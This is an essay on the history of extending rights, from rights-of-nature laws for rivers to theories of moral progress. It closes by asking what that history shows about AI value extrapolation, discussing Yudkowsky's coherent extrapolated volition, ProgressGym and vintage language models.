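Colombia's Constitutional Court recognised the Atrato as a holder of rights after communities along the river campaigned against its pollution. The court made the government and the communities joint guardians. In 2019, Bangladesh's High Court declared the River Turag a legal person and extended the same status to every river in the country. Reissland Lichman (2026), in *Granting legal rights to rivers fails to halt pollution, SEI report warns*, summarises a study of both rivers by the Stockholm Environment Institute. The study found relative success on the Atrato, because the people living there shared responsibility for the river and its management drew on Indigenous knowledge. It found less success on the Turag, where communities had little representation and could not enforce the river's rights against powerful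 polluters. Local guardianship is a plausible explanation for the difference, since a right has little effect if nobody has the means to enforce it, but two rivers are too few to prove this.

The Indian ruling came on 20 March 2017, the day New Zealand's Act received royal assent. Indian law already treated Hindu deities as legal persons that could own temple property, which made it fairly easy for the High Court of Uttarakhand to give two sacred rivers legal personhood too. The court made state officials the rivers' guardians, in the place of parents. The state government appealed, partly because it wanted to know whether flood victims could now sue the rivers and the officials who represented them. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July. New Zealand's drafters had considered this problem, and their Act protects the Whanganui's guardians from personal liability if they act in good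 faith and leaves the Crown with certain liabilities for the riverbed.

After fertiliser from nearby farms fed algae in Spain's Mar Menor lagoon and fish died in huge numbers, residents gathered more than 600,000 signatures for a law giving the lagoon rights. It was Europe's first such law for an ecosystem, and Spain's Constitutional Court upheld it in 2024. Separate regional rules already limited fertiliser near the lagoon, so if the water recovers, it will be hard to tell how much the lagoon's legal rights contributed.

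### Lake Erie and the state bans

In August 2014, toxic algae in Lake Erie made the tap water in Toledo, Ohio, unsafe to drink for nearly three days. In 2019 the city's voters adopted a bill of rights for the lake, including a right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve". A farming business sued the next day, and a federal judge struck the measure down in 2020 (Fornes, 2026, *Is the Detroit River alive?*). The judge found it too vague for a farmer to know how much fertiliser he could use, and thought a single city had no power to regulate a lake bordering several states and Canada. Both objections seem reasonable, even if one wants a cleaner lake.

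Ohio's legislature had already acted to keep such cases out of its courts. When CELDF announced its 2026 report, it listed Ohio, Florida, Idaho and Utah as states that have banned rights of nature. It also admitted that the movement is on "shaky ground" and complained that some supporters have weakened their own proposals until they barely matter. Because CELDF is a campaign group, this admission is more convincing than its count of countries.

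Idaho and Utah passed laws against legal personhood that cover more than nature. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". Utah's 2024 law stops state bodies from recognising personhood in a similar list that includes plants, land, bodies of water and the weather. Earth Law Center's *Earth Law Chronicles* followed the Utah bill through the legislature under the title "Utah Legal Personhood Amendments".

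These bans treat very different cases alike. The best argument for making an elephant a legal person is that she can suffer, and nobody thinks the weather can. Whether any AI system has experiences is a separate question, which a legislature can't settle by listing AI alongside rivers. Neither list includes companies, which have no experiences either, so the legislators apparently accepted nonhuman legal persons when they were useful. Stone had connected these cases in 1972, remarking in a footnote that his analysis might help people think about rights for animals, "humanoids" and computers.

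A ban of this kind also restricts future cases more than an ordinary refusal does. Other judges remained free to disagree after the Michigan courts rejected the chimpanzees' case, but Utah's state bodies cannot consider the next case on its merits unless the legislature changes the law.

### Who decides what a river wants?

Critics of the movement object mainly to its cost and to who gets to decide. In *Rights of Nature*, a National Review column, Smith (2026) warns of endless litigation if anyone who believes nature's rights are being violated can sue. Smith also expects decisions about jobs and investment to pass from elected lawmakers to specialist lawyers and bureaucrats.

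The law professor Noah Sachs has developed the second complaint in two papers. In *A Wrong Turn with the Rights of Nature Movement*, Sachs (2024) argues that the rights are vague, that nobody can say where one natural entity stops and another begins, and that the idea has no limiting principle. In *Anti-Democratic Rights of Nature*, Sachs (2025) adds that if every living thing could go to court, judges protecting organisms that aren't even endangered could set aside laws that most voters support, and some people would be telling others what nature requires.

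Stone answered that he could tell from its dry, yellowing blades that his lawn wanted water, and with more confidence than a government lawyer could tell whether the United States wanted to appeal a case. But the lawn is a misleading example. It needs water only because Stone wants it to stay a green lawn, and without water it might turn into a healthy dry meadow. Similarly, a dam turns part of a river into a lake with different fish. People can have excellent reasons to prefer the river, but nothing about the water itself makes the river better than the lake. An elephant's misery, by contrast, is bad for her whatever her owner wants.

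A river's guardian needs some standard for what is good for the river, so it matters a great deal who the guardian is. New Zealand dealt with this fairly well by writing the standard into the Act and letting people with a long connection to the river choose half the guardians. Letting anyone sue on a forest's behalf is a weaker solution, because two people who disagree about what is good for the forest can both claim to speak for it.

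The complaint that rights-of-nature laws restrict too much is mostly about the future. Sachs accepts that the movement doesn't currently threaten democracy and that much of the existing legislation goes unenforced. Outside Ecuador, these laws have more often had too little effect than too much.

### What drove recognition

The timing suggests that particular local disputes drove this extension of rights. Stone's argument was already 34 years old when a plan to fill a pit with waste led Tamaqua to adopt its ordinance. The argument still mattered because it gave frightened residents a legal remedy they probably would not have thought of themselves. Stone's article influenced CELDF, which took the idea to Pennsylvania and then to Ecuador.

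Most governments gave up little they expected to miss. New Zealand paid a substantial sum but kept control of the water, and the Indian judges put the rivers in the care of officials already responsible for them. Ecuador's court accepted a real loss at Los Cedros, which is the best evidence in these cases of a decision made on principle, though courts aren't responsible for the national budget.

The people who live beside a river can press for its rights. Whanganui Māori had a treaty, an organised community and the patience to pursue a claim for more than a century. The selection of rivers fits the explanation that such pressure drove the extension of rights. If rivers had gained rights because they matter in themselves, we would expect remote rivers to have gained them about as often as those with determined human neighbours. Ecuador's constitution is again the main exception, since it covers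 nature everywhere in the country.

Toledo's law lasted a year and the Indian ruling about four months, while Ecuador's provisions have lasted since 2008 and New Zealand's since 2017. The difference probably has more to do with legal rank than with belief. Ecuador's constitution protects nature's rights from ordinary legislation, which Hohfeld would call an immunity. Toledo's voters could not give Lake Erie that protection against the state of Ohio. The Whanganui lacks it too, because New Zealand's Parliament can repeal the Act by a simple majority. But repeal would break a treaty settlement with the iwi, so the river is safer than its legal status alone suggests.

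## Does the record show moral progress or only the success of present values?

Most of the lasting extensions of rights since 1789 have run in one direction, from men of property to poorer men, racial minorities and women, and recently to a few animals and rivers. Their causes were mixed, and only a few of the extensions seem to have depended mainly on argument.

These changes in moral belief and practice were *moral progress* only if they were improvements. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell think the cause of a change also matters. In 212 the emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to all free men in the Roman Empire. This was an improvement by most modern standards, but some historians think he wanted more taxpayers and soldiers. Buchanan and Powell count a change as progress in the "robust" sense only if it involves people using or improving their moral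 capacities, for example by reasoning more consistently or sympathising with strangers. They think the abolition of slavery qualifies because campaigners' moral appeals helped overcome strong opposing interests. They also judge progress locally, so abolition can be progress even if the world as a whole became worse in the same years.

### When people can afford to include strangers

Buchanan and Powell think human hostility to outsiders works in a similar way to the armour of water fleas. Some species of water flea grow spines and helmets only if they detect the chemical traces of predators while developing. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so it is worth having only in dangerous water. In their view, people who grow up with signs of threat, such as disease, raids or competition for food, confine their concern to their own group. Where such signs are absent and strangers offer trade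 or marriage, people can become more open.

Buchanan and Powell describe inclusive morality as a "luxury good" that spreads and lasts only where people are fairly safe and prosperous. They expect people to lose it if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe they have returned. Leaders who would benefit from that fear have a reason to spread it. Abbé Maury's warning that Jewish lenders would soon own half of Alsace is an example. Buchanan and Powell therefore conclude that further progress is not inevitable and may not even be probable.

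The theory explains hostility to foreigners better than it explains the treatment of women. Cofnas (2019) points out in *A debunking explanation for moral progress* that men oppressed women because women had less power and men could ignore what they wanted, not because men took them for dangerous outsiders who carried disease.

### Convergence as evidence of moral truth

The philosopher Michael Huemer goes further in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, arguing from the same history that societies are becoming more liberal because liberal values are objectively correct. By "liberal" he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual, and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. Some of his evidence has little to do with rights. The murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3, and societies that once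 executed adulterers now let their spouses divorce them. He also counts no genuine democracies in 1800 and about half of all countries as democracies now.

Huemer thinks that explaining each change separately would require a large coincidence. Industry may have made slavery inefficient, but that would not explain why torture, conquest and the exclusion of women lost support in the same few centuries. He prefers a single explanation, that people are gradually discovering moral truths, much as astronomers in Japan, Egypt and Venezuela have come to agree about the age of the Earth.

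Moral facts can't directly cause events, so he has to explain how they could affect a law. He supposes that people can grasp some moral truths by reason, as they grasp truths of mathematics, though culture and emotion usually mislead them. In any society, a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and notice one of its errors, though rarely all of them. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once the reformers have won, the next generation starts from their position and can notice some of the errors they missed.

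Huemer's account describes Locke's successors quite well. He is less convincing when he adds that reformers tend to win because they are more rational than their opponents and hold more influential positions. Most of the core supporters of British abolition belonged to churches whose members could not attend the universities, and the rebels of Saint-Domingue held no such positions.

Another single explanation is rising wealth, which the economist Robin Hanson argues in *Testing Moral Progress* fits the evidence better than moral learning does. In a passage quoted in *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), he writes that one of the two main ways in which national values differ is closely related to average national wealth. Huemer had rejected this kind of explanation because the rich aristocrats of the past were not at all liberal. But a society's wealth can affect people differently from their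 own wealth. Hanson points out, for example, that rich people save more than poor people, yet rich societies don't save more than poor ones.

*Contra Huemer On Morals* makes the same point about clothes. The rich gave up ornate dress after the Industrial Revolution, when anyone could afford it and it no longer showed rank. Nobody thinks they had discovered the objectively correct way to dress. If wealth can change many tastes at once, it might also change many moral attitudes at once, and their changing together would not be a coincidence. But wealth can't be the whole explanation, because Switzerland was already one of the richest countries in the world when its men voted against women's suffrage in 1959.

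Cofnas instead argues that rights spread because most people resist abuse when they can, and sympathise with others more easily as life becomes less violent. He thinks bands of hunter-gatherers overthrew their bullying leaders long before farming brought hierarchy back, so the modern trend is partly a return to earlier equality. This explanation doesn't require anyone to perceive a moral truth, so it counts against Huemer's view that people discover moral truths through reason. It is less damaging to the idea of progress. If oppression is wrong largely because of what it does to people, their objections are relevant evidence that it is wrong. One can also believe in progress without believing in objective moral facts, as in *Moral Teleology*.

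### Hindsight

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that the trend towards extending rights is evidence of moral progress. We learned our values from the societies that history produced, so history naturally seems to lead towards them. People with different values would also see their own history as progress towards those values.

Values that change at random can seem, in hindsight, to have moved toward those of the present. Suppose a society's values move one step left or right each year, according to the toss of a coin. After *n* years they will typically be about √*n* steps from where they began. Looking back, the society was typically about 10 steps from its present values a hundred years ago, 5 steps away 25 years ago, and 1 step away last year. Historians who took its present values to be true would see a long and accelerating approach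 to the truth, since the first 5 steps took 75 years and the last 5 took only 25. A process with no direction would therefore look, to the people at the end of it, much like the accelerating liberal change of the last two centuries, which Huemer treats as part of what needs explaining.

Huemer's better reply is that attitudes to slavery, war, torture and women all moved towards one coherent outlook, which random changes on separate issues would not produce. But people also make their values coherent by arguing with each other, as Clermont-Tonnerre did with the French deputies. Arguments from consistency extend whatever principle people start with, so coherence is evidence that these arguments persuade people, not that the starting principle was right. A society that started from rank or ritual purity could also have come to apply that principle more consistently.

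Buchanan and Powell accept that present judgements about progress are provisional and may be wrong, but they think some are more trustworthy than others because people reached them with good factual information, without excluding other points of view, and with some protection against bias. Great inequality makes such judgement harder. As an example, they cite a letter, quoted by Tocqueville, from a French aristocrat to her daughter. She writes as an affectionate grandmother, then mentions with approval that the authorities have broken a tax protester on the wheel and hanged others, which she thinks will teach people not to throw stones into their governor's garden.

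This improves on judging the past by whether it agrees with us. It doesn't remove the difficulty completely, because a defender of hierarchy would reject the condition that everyone should take part in the discussion as equals. Buchanan and Powell can answer that excluded people know things that others don't, but that only gives an evidential reason to include them and doesn't yet show that justice requires it.

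### One wave or many discoveries

Agreement between many societies is weaker evidence of moral progress if most of them copied their values from the same source. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that liberal values may have spread in a single large wave, and that different values could easily have spread instead. Modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, or much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War.

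Societies often copied extensions of rights from one another, sometimes under duress. Britain's own campaign for abolition may have depended on unusual circumstances, but Britain then spread abolition through treaties and naval force. Colonial powers and conquerors brought women's suffrage to many countries. Forethought's essay also cites the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890 after years of pressure from the US federal government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People who adopt a rule because they must can come to believe in it sincerely, so sincere agreement today is weak evidence that anyone was persuaded.

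Huemer could reply that science also spread from a few places, and nobody doubts astronomy for that reason. But a scientist in Cairo can check the age of the Earth without deferring to the people who first worked it out. The comparison with science therefore works best where people could refuse a moral change and had some way to judge it, as Swiss men did after watching several cantons let women vote in local affairs. It works badly for countries under occupation, although Germany and Japan kept the democracy they adopted after 1945.

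The evidence from people without rights is more independent. Slaves ran away and rebelled in societies that had no contact with each other. A lasting mass movement against slavery among people who were not enslaved may have arisen only once.

### If conditions change

Perhaps the trend did have a steady cause, and industrial societies favoured equality because it made them richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this would give no reason to expect the trend to outlast the economy that produced it. If machines come to do nearly all useful work, human labour will lose its economic value, and any part of the trend that depended on that value will be lost too.

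How far automation puts these rights at risk depends on which feature of industrial society produced them. Strikers and soldiers won rights because others needed their work, and automation would remove that influence. In Doepke and Tertilt's model, husbands gave up power over their wives because education had begun to pay, and under automation it would stop paying. But in Buchanan and Powell's theory, inclusion depends on safety and plenty, so we would expect more of it if automation made everyone secure, even if machines did the work. The Gulf monarchies are a discouraging comparison, because oil and gas have made several of them very rich without much need for their citizens' labour, and their rulers have shared wealth far more readily than power. They are few, though, and differ from industrial democracies in many other ways.

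### Who has lost standing

Huemer finds it difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved away from liberal values. A person who thinks in terms of an expanding circle of concern might say the same about groups. But it is easy to find beings that people used to protect or obey and now mostly don't:

| Who | What they had | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| God and the saints | Land given in their names in medieval England, and laws against blasphemy | Belief weakened, and England and Wales abolished the offence of blasphemy in 2008 |
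| Souls in purgatory | Endowments that paid English priests to pray for them | Reformers denied that the prayers helped, and the Crown took the property in 1547 |
| Dead parents in imperial China | A legal duty on officials to leave their posts and mourn for over two years | The empire fell, and later governments dropped the duty |
| Animals as defendants | Trials for wrongdoing, as late as the nineteenth century | Courts stopped holding animals responsible |
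| Foetuses | Bans on abortion in many countries | Legislatures and courts relaxed the bans, especially after 1960 |

The example of animal trials comes from *What is (and was) a person* (Ash, Stammbach and Tobia, 2023). A pig is no worse off when courts stop trying pigs, but it loses a status that people now reserve for humans and companies.

For someone who shares the modern view of the facts, the first two rows can be explained by a change in factual beliefs. If there is no purgatory, nobody in it lost anything, and the principle that we should help those who suffer stayed the same. This explanation doesn't cover the dead, who certainly existed. Whether we can wrong them by forgetting them is a moral question, and the answer has shifted mostly against them, though not everywhere. Since 1990, for instance, American law has required federally funded museums to return Native American remains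 to their tribes. Foetuses are a still harder case, because people who give them full moral status see an enormous loss where others see a gain in women's freedom.

Given this list, we can speak of "expansion" only in a narrower sense. Far more living people hold basic legal rights now than in 1789, but the circle as a whole has both grown and shifted towards beings that can suffer here and now. If we count only those beings, we find growth, but a medieval priest or a Confucian official would not have counted that way. The list is less of a problem for Huemer's own claim, because repealing a blasphemy law is a liberal change even though it takes protection away from God.

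MacAskill and Moorhouse add losses by the standards of total utilitarianism, a modern theory that favors the greatest sum of happiness and so counts extra happy lives as good. If American women had continued to have at least four children each on average, the United States would now have over a billion people. On this theory, the smaller families of the last two centuries may have prevented an enormous amount of happiness. They also mention the great rise in imprisonment. They suggest that such losses are easy to overlook because anyone who points one out has to defend a view that most people now dislike.

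### Measuring concern in old books

Researchers can check the trend without choosing famous reforms by studying the language of old books. The usual tool is the *word embedding*, a list of numbers that a computer assigns to each word based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words used in similar surroundings, such as "fork" and "knife", get similar numbers. Researchers compute a separate set for each decade to see how the words that appear near a given word have changed.

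*Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment* (Leach, Kitchin and Sutton, 2023) tracks 84 words for family members, allies, marginalised people, outsiders, animals and parts of nature. For each decade from the 1830s to the 1990s, it measures how much more closely each word was associated with words such as "care" and "sympathy" than with words such as "neglect" and "apathy". The average score rose over time, even after allowing for a general increase in positive language. It rose more for words such as "pauper", "disabled" and "Jew" than for family and allies. But across all 84 words, those with the lowest scores did not clearly rise faster than those with the highest. This looks more like language becoming more caring in general, with an extra gain for marginalised people, than like concern spreading steadily outwards from family and allies.

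Leach and colleagues describe the trends as modest and smaller than the differences between groups. The measure doesn't distinguish who is caring for whom, so a book in which natives help settlers might raise the score for "native". The 84 words include no gods, ancestors, souls or foetuses, so the study couldn't have detected the losses in the table above.

*Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) compared words with standard lists of terms for virtues and vices, decade by decade from 1800 to 1999. "Slavery" moved towards the vices, with a drop around the American Civil War, while "democracy" moved towards the virtues. The method correctly sorts words of known moral tone into good and bad about 90 percent of the time, but it assigns them to the right one of ten finer categories only 59 percent of the time. The paper labels early "democracy"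 as subversion in one place and as respect for authority in another. The shifts are also tiny, plotted on a scale whose marked limits correspond to odds of about 51 to 49.

The two studies are not independent, since both rely mainly on the same ready-made embeddings of English-language Google Books. Ash and colleagues used a separate American collection and asked a more precise question, whether writers describe a being as one that acts or one that feels. In the early nineteenth century, writers described men more as acting and women more as feeling. The gap in acting has since closed, but writers still describe women more as feeling. Compared with wild animals, domestic animals have increasingly been described as feeling, especially since the 1980s, but not as acting. Writers in the 1820s readily described women's feelings when hardly any woman could vote, so concern for a group's feelings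 is evidently compatible with denying it power.

All three studies measure what people published in one language. They support the claim that attitudes changed, which few people doubted, but they can't show whether the change was an improvement.

### Evidence that does not assume present values

Agreement alone would not be enough to show moral progress, because people can come to agree for reasons unrelated to good reasoning. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that a moral realist must therefore show that people agreed for the right reasons.

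Predictions people made at the time, such as Condorcet's fears about sudden emancipation, are promising evidence because we can check them without first agreeing on values. If people changed sides because such predictions failed, as Swiss men may have done when predictions about family life failed, they learned something. A fair count also has to include predictions that came true, such as the planters' warning that freed people would not go on working as before.

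A defender of moral progress could also ask whether people who have lived under both arrangements choose to go back. The most informative answers would come from people who gave up a privilege and could safely say they regretted it. If husbands, former masters and established churches rarely wanted the old rules back after living under the new ones, while people fairly often moved from supporting the old rules to supporting the new, that difference would not depend on our own approval of the new rules. The Swiss cantons come close to such a test, but the American South does not, since many white southerners lived under both arrangements and worked hard to restore the old one.

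Anyone using either test would have to choose the list of changes in advance and include refusals, reversals and beings that lost standing. Even then, neither test could settle what we owe to the dead or to people not yet born, because they can't compare one arrangement with another.

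## What the record can show about machines that extrapolate human values

An AI system could be designed to act on people's present values, but one built that way in Britain in 1750 would have tolerated slavery. Supporters of *value extrapolation* want the system to work out what people would value if they knew more and reasoned better. The history of rights can look like an early test of this idea, because people who already believed in liberty and equality eventually freed slaves and gave women the vote.

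### Fred and the diamond

The AI researcher Yudkowsky (2004) explained extrapolation in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Somebody who knows this and hands him box A has obeyed Fred without helping him. If Fred had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B, and that choice is his *volition*.

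Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should start from humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which he summarised as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we want to be, and had matured in each other's company. Knowing more corrects mistakes, and thinking faster gives people more time to find better plans. The third condition covers cases such as someone who wants to kill out of a hatred that he himself disapproves of. The last is there because people change their minds partly by dealing with one another, so a machine that modelled each of us thinking alone would misjudge what we want.

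The volition is "coherent" where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. A strong and settled wish held by 10 percent of humanity could block a weak, confused one held by 60 percent, so this is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky also named three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy: *spread*, when the result is unpredictable; *muddle*, when a person's wishes contradict each other; and *distance*, when the result would be hard to explain to the person as they are now. He wanted the machine to need much better evidence for doing something new on people's behalf than for stopping something they would regret, though he had second thoughts about building this rule in from the start.

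Extrapolation is easy to confuse with copying what people think now, or with forecasting what they will think later. The French legislators who abolished colonial slavery in February 1794 show the difference:

| Task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating present values | What do the legislators want? | An end to slavery |
| Predicting future opinion | What will France's rulers want in eight years? | Slavery again |
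| Extrapolating values | What would the legislators want if they knew more and reasoned better? | Nobody can look this up |

A machine that had forecast correctly in 1794 and acted on its forecast would have put free people back into slavery. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work about AI safety, gives two more reasons not to rely on forecasts. The AI would influence the opinions it was forecasting, and in a thousand years people might have accidentally damaged their own brains and be blissfully content with anything. The entry therefore counts a change of mind only if it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. In its example, if ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it their own values, it might have pursued glorious deaths in battle forever, so they would have done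 better to give it a method for correcting those values.

Such a method may not always have a definite result. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about a mathematical game. If the hunter learned enough mathematics, he might come to care about the game too, but it would be odd to say that he had wanted this all along. Fred's case is simple because he wanted the diamond from the beginning. Many moral changes may be more like the hunter's. If so, what people end up wanting could depend on what they happen to learn first.

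### The argument from history

Yudkowsky appealed to the history of rights. He wrote that humanity's moral ideas had "improved greatly over the last few thousand years", recalled that Black Americans had recently had to ride at the back of the bus, and asked whether we might look like barbarians to people living soon after us. He wanted the machine to extrapolate our moral growth far enough to find practices that we would come to see as we now see slavery. His possible examples included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

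One can turn this into an argument for trusting the machine's conclusions:

1. Past extensions of rights came from people reasoning out values they already held.
2. A machine could do that reasoning.
3. The results were good.
4. So the results of the machine's reasoning would be good.

The same history supports a more modest argument. Many people in the past took part in something terrible that seemed normal to them. We may be doing the same, so nobody should permanently fix our present values in a machine. This argument requires only that slavery was wrong and that people failed to see it, so it holds equally well whether sermons or revolts ended slavery. The argument for trusting the machine requires much more, because it depends on how rights came to be extended.

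Only a few extensions came mainly from reasoning. The best examples are the admission of French Jews to citizenship and the Swiss vote of 1971. The British campaign against slavery needed revolts and elections as well as conviction to succeed. Nobody would arrive at the £10 limit in the Reform Act of 1832 by reasoning from a principle.

Reasoning also led people in the wrong direction. If Hunt is right, it encouraged theories of racial inequality, and it helped companies in American courts while Black Americans were losing there. A machine that only made people's principles consistent could make both kinds of mistake.

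A machine could plausibly do the logical part of extrapolating human values. It could detect, as John Adams did, that the case for excluding poor men from the vote also covered women. But a machine that had only the values of Massachusetts in 1776 would need some further fact or principle to decide whether to give the vote to both groups or neither.

People often learned such facts only by trying things, as the Swiss cantons did with women's suffrage and the British did with free labour. A machine would have to predict the results, including what freed people would do and say, though most of them had left few written records of what they wanted. Yudkowsky thought social interaction was probably too complex to predict exactly, which is one reason he wanted the machine to keep track of spread.

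Whether the results were good depends on whose values we use to judge them, and hindsight makes our own history look like progress. Most of us are still right to be confident that abolishing slavery was good. We should be less confident when judging all the changes together, since the same centuries brought corporate election spending and factory farming.

Even if people had reasoned their way to every extension of rights, and every result had been good, that record would be weak evidence that a machine would do as well. People usually extended rights in small steps, with time to notice mistakes in between. A machine might take the equivalent of twenty such steps in an afternoon and reach a conclusion that nobody alive could assess.

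### How much five cases can prove

Suppose we think it equally likely that reasoning or something else was the main cause of the extensions of rights. We then find five extensions, each of which was twice as likely to happen the way it did if reasoning was the main cause as if something else was. With these invented numbers, the odds that reasoning was the main cause become 32 to 1 if the five cases are independent, but only 2 to 1 if the first case made the other four inevitable.

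If the cases are independent, each one doubles the odds, so five cases give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32 to 1 in favour of reasoning. But if the last four extensions happened only because other countries copied the first or a navy imposed it on them, they add almost no evidence, and the odds stay at about 2 to 1.

| Evidence | Odds for reasoning | Probability, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent cases, all favouring reasoning | 32 to 1 | 97% |
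| Five independent cases, three favouring reasoning and two against | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| One case and four offshoots that add nothing | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| One case and four offshoots that each raise the odds by a tenth | 2.9 to 1 | 75% |

The record is closer to the lower rows, because the French decisions about Jews, free men of colour and slaves all came out of one revolution, and outside powers brought abolition and women's suffrage to many countries. Many cases point to interest or power, and a fair tally has to include them too.

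The whole argument is less likely to hold than the claim that reasoning was the main cause, because it also requires that a machine could do the same reasoning and that the results were good. If we were 97 percent sure of the first claim and 80 percent sure of each of the other two, the chance that all three are true would be about 62 percent, assuming they are independent. If we were only 67 percent sure of the first claim, it would be about 43 percent.

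### A good method that people rarely used

A supporter of extrapolation can reply that none of this counts against the method. For most of history, doctors chose treatments by tradition and hardly anyone ran a controlled trial, but that is no criticism of controlled trials. Similarly, if legislators mostly widened the vote to win elections, that doesn't show what they would have decided if they had known more and had nothing to gain.

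I think this reply succeeds as a defence of extrapolation, but anyone who uses it can't also cite the history of rights as the method's track record. We trust controlled trials because their results hold up when doctors treat new patients, and moral reflection has no such record. The closest thing to one is the predictions people made when they opposed an extension of rights, such as Condorcet's fears about sudden emancipation. Where a refusal rested on such a prediction, better information could have corrected it. History best supports this part of extrapolation, which is also the part most like giving Fred the right box.

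### Would people want to reflect?

Many AI researchers seem to assume that people suspect they are confused about morality and would like to reason their way to better views. The computer engineer Wei Dai worries that this is true of few people besides moral philosophers and some of the researchers themselves. Dai thinks most people whose values the machine would extrapolate take their morality from whatever earns respect in their group. If they knew more and thought faster, they might only become better at earning it.

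The British campaign against the slave trade fits this description fairly well. In Brown's account, it owed much to the prestige of opposing the trade. Status did much good there because the people whose respect mattered had come to admire the right cause. But people can admire almost anything. If morality follows status, a machine would have to predict what people will admire under conditions that have never existed, and the spread of possible answers could be enormous.

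One possible answer is that status affects which values people profess more than which ones they hold. Switzerland offers a little evidence for this. In 1971, most Swiss men supported women's suffrage in a secret ballot, where they could gain little respect from how they voted. In Appenzell Innerrhoden, where men voted on local affairs by raising their hands in front of their neighbours, they still refused to let women take part in 1990. The half-canton was also small, rural and conservative, so public voting may not be the reason.

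Another answer relies on self-knowledge. Arbital describes someone who sincerely believes that he wants to outlaw green shoes out of goodness. If he could see a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change his mind. This works for people who are ashamed of their motives, but someone who learned that he held his opinions mainly to impress his friends might not mind, and might keep those opinions.

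### Whose values count

The results also depend on who is included at the start. The Arbital entry proposes extrapolating the wishes of every living human, including young children and members of tribes that have never heard of AI. This group is far more inclusive than any legislature that has decided on an extension of rights. The proposal leaves out other animals, partly because we might be wrong about their moral importance and partly because their extrapolated wishes might be very strange. The entry adds that other mammals aren't sponsoring the project and can't get angry at the people who run it.

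That last reason also appears in the history of farm animals. Arbital replies that most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence had made everyone rich, so even a small minority that strongly objected could protect them. British Dissenters had a somewhat similar influence over slavery. The reply is plausible for animals if people would have to give up little to protect them.

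It works less well if the majority has something to gain. The same entry describes a case in which 90 percent of people, even after extrapolation, would happily live in a world where they could own artificial beings with minds of their own as slaves. It suggests letting the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors veto the result. This might prevent a disaster, but it would give a small group the final decision over everyone else, which the proposal was supposed to avoid. The contributors might also resemble the planters more than the Dissenters.

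### ProgressGym

Researchers have started to use historical text to test whether machines can learn how values change. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of books, laws, newspapers and other documents from 1221 to 2022. They trained 18 language models, a smaller and a larger one for each of nine centuries, on text from that century. They then described each model's values by its answers to 5,104 questions, grouped under 19 headings such as fairness, loyalty and attitudes to authority.

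The models stood in for the people of their centuries. A separate AI system learned from their preferences one century at a time and had to complete three tasks. The simplest approach, which the paper calls "lifelong", was to keep retraining the system on the current century's preferences. Two others projected the trend forward, by one century or by two. These are the scores for one of the two training methods that the team tried, which did better in most comparisons:

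| Task | What the system had to do | Following | Projecting one century | Projecting two centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Follow | Keep up with each century's values | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| PG-Predict | Come close to the values of later centuries | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| PG-Coevolve | Influence simulated people so that they come close to later values | 36.7 | 36.5 | 39.0 |

Each score is a sum of similarities across centuries, so scores can only be compared within a row. Surprisingly, on PG-Predict, a system that did not try to forecast scored slightly higher than those that did. With the other training method, some of the projections beat simple following, but none reached 31.7. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

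ProgressGym's tasks test prediction more than extrapolation, because a system scores highly by closely matching what later people valued. A system tested on the eighteenth century would do well by anticipating the racial theories of the nineteenth. Qiu and colleagues say that they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but closeness to later values measures progress only if history went the right way.

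Another problem is that all 18 stand-in models began as copies of Llama 3, a modern model that had already been trained on text about abolition, women's suffrage and the civil rights movement before anyone trained it on medieval texts. Qiu and colleagues report that the models seemed to have a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Almost all the text was also in English, so at best the models could show how one group of societies changed.

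### Models that stop in 1913 and 1930

By 2026 several teams had gone further and built *vintage language models*, which are trained from scratch only on text written before a chosen date. The largest described that spring was Talkie-1930, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English text from before 1931. They also built a "modern twin" with the same design and trained it on web pages, so that others could compare the two.

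It is hard to keep later information out of such a model. Talkie contains information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and even some details of the Second World War, because documents with wrong dates or modern footnotes got through the filters. Levine and colleagues trained it to hold a conversation using old etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, but then used a modern AI model to grade its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. They accept that this must have shaped its behaviour. For a moral experiment, this influence matters more than the information about Roosevelt, because a modern model may give higher grades to answers that reflect modern values.

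Talkie isn't firmly located in 1930 either. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen asked 100 copies what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. When he asked 70 copies about themselves, the personas they described were overwhelmingly male and surprisingly often lived in London. The model reflects a century of published writing, which leaves out most of the people who were demanding rights.

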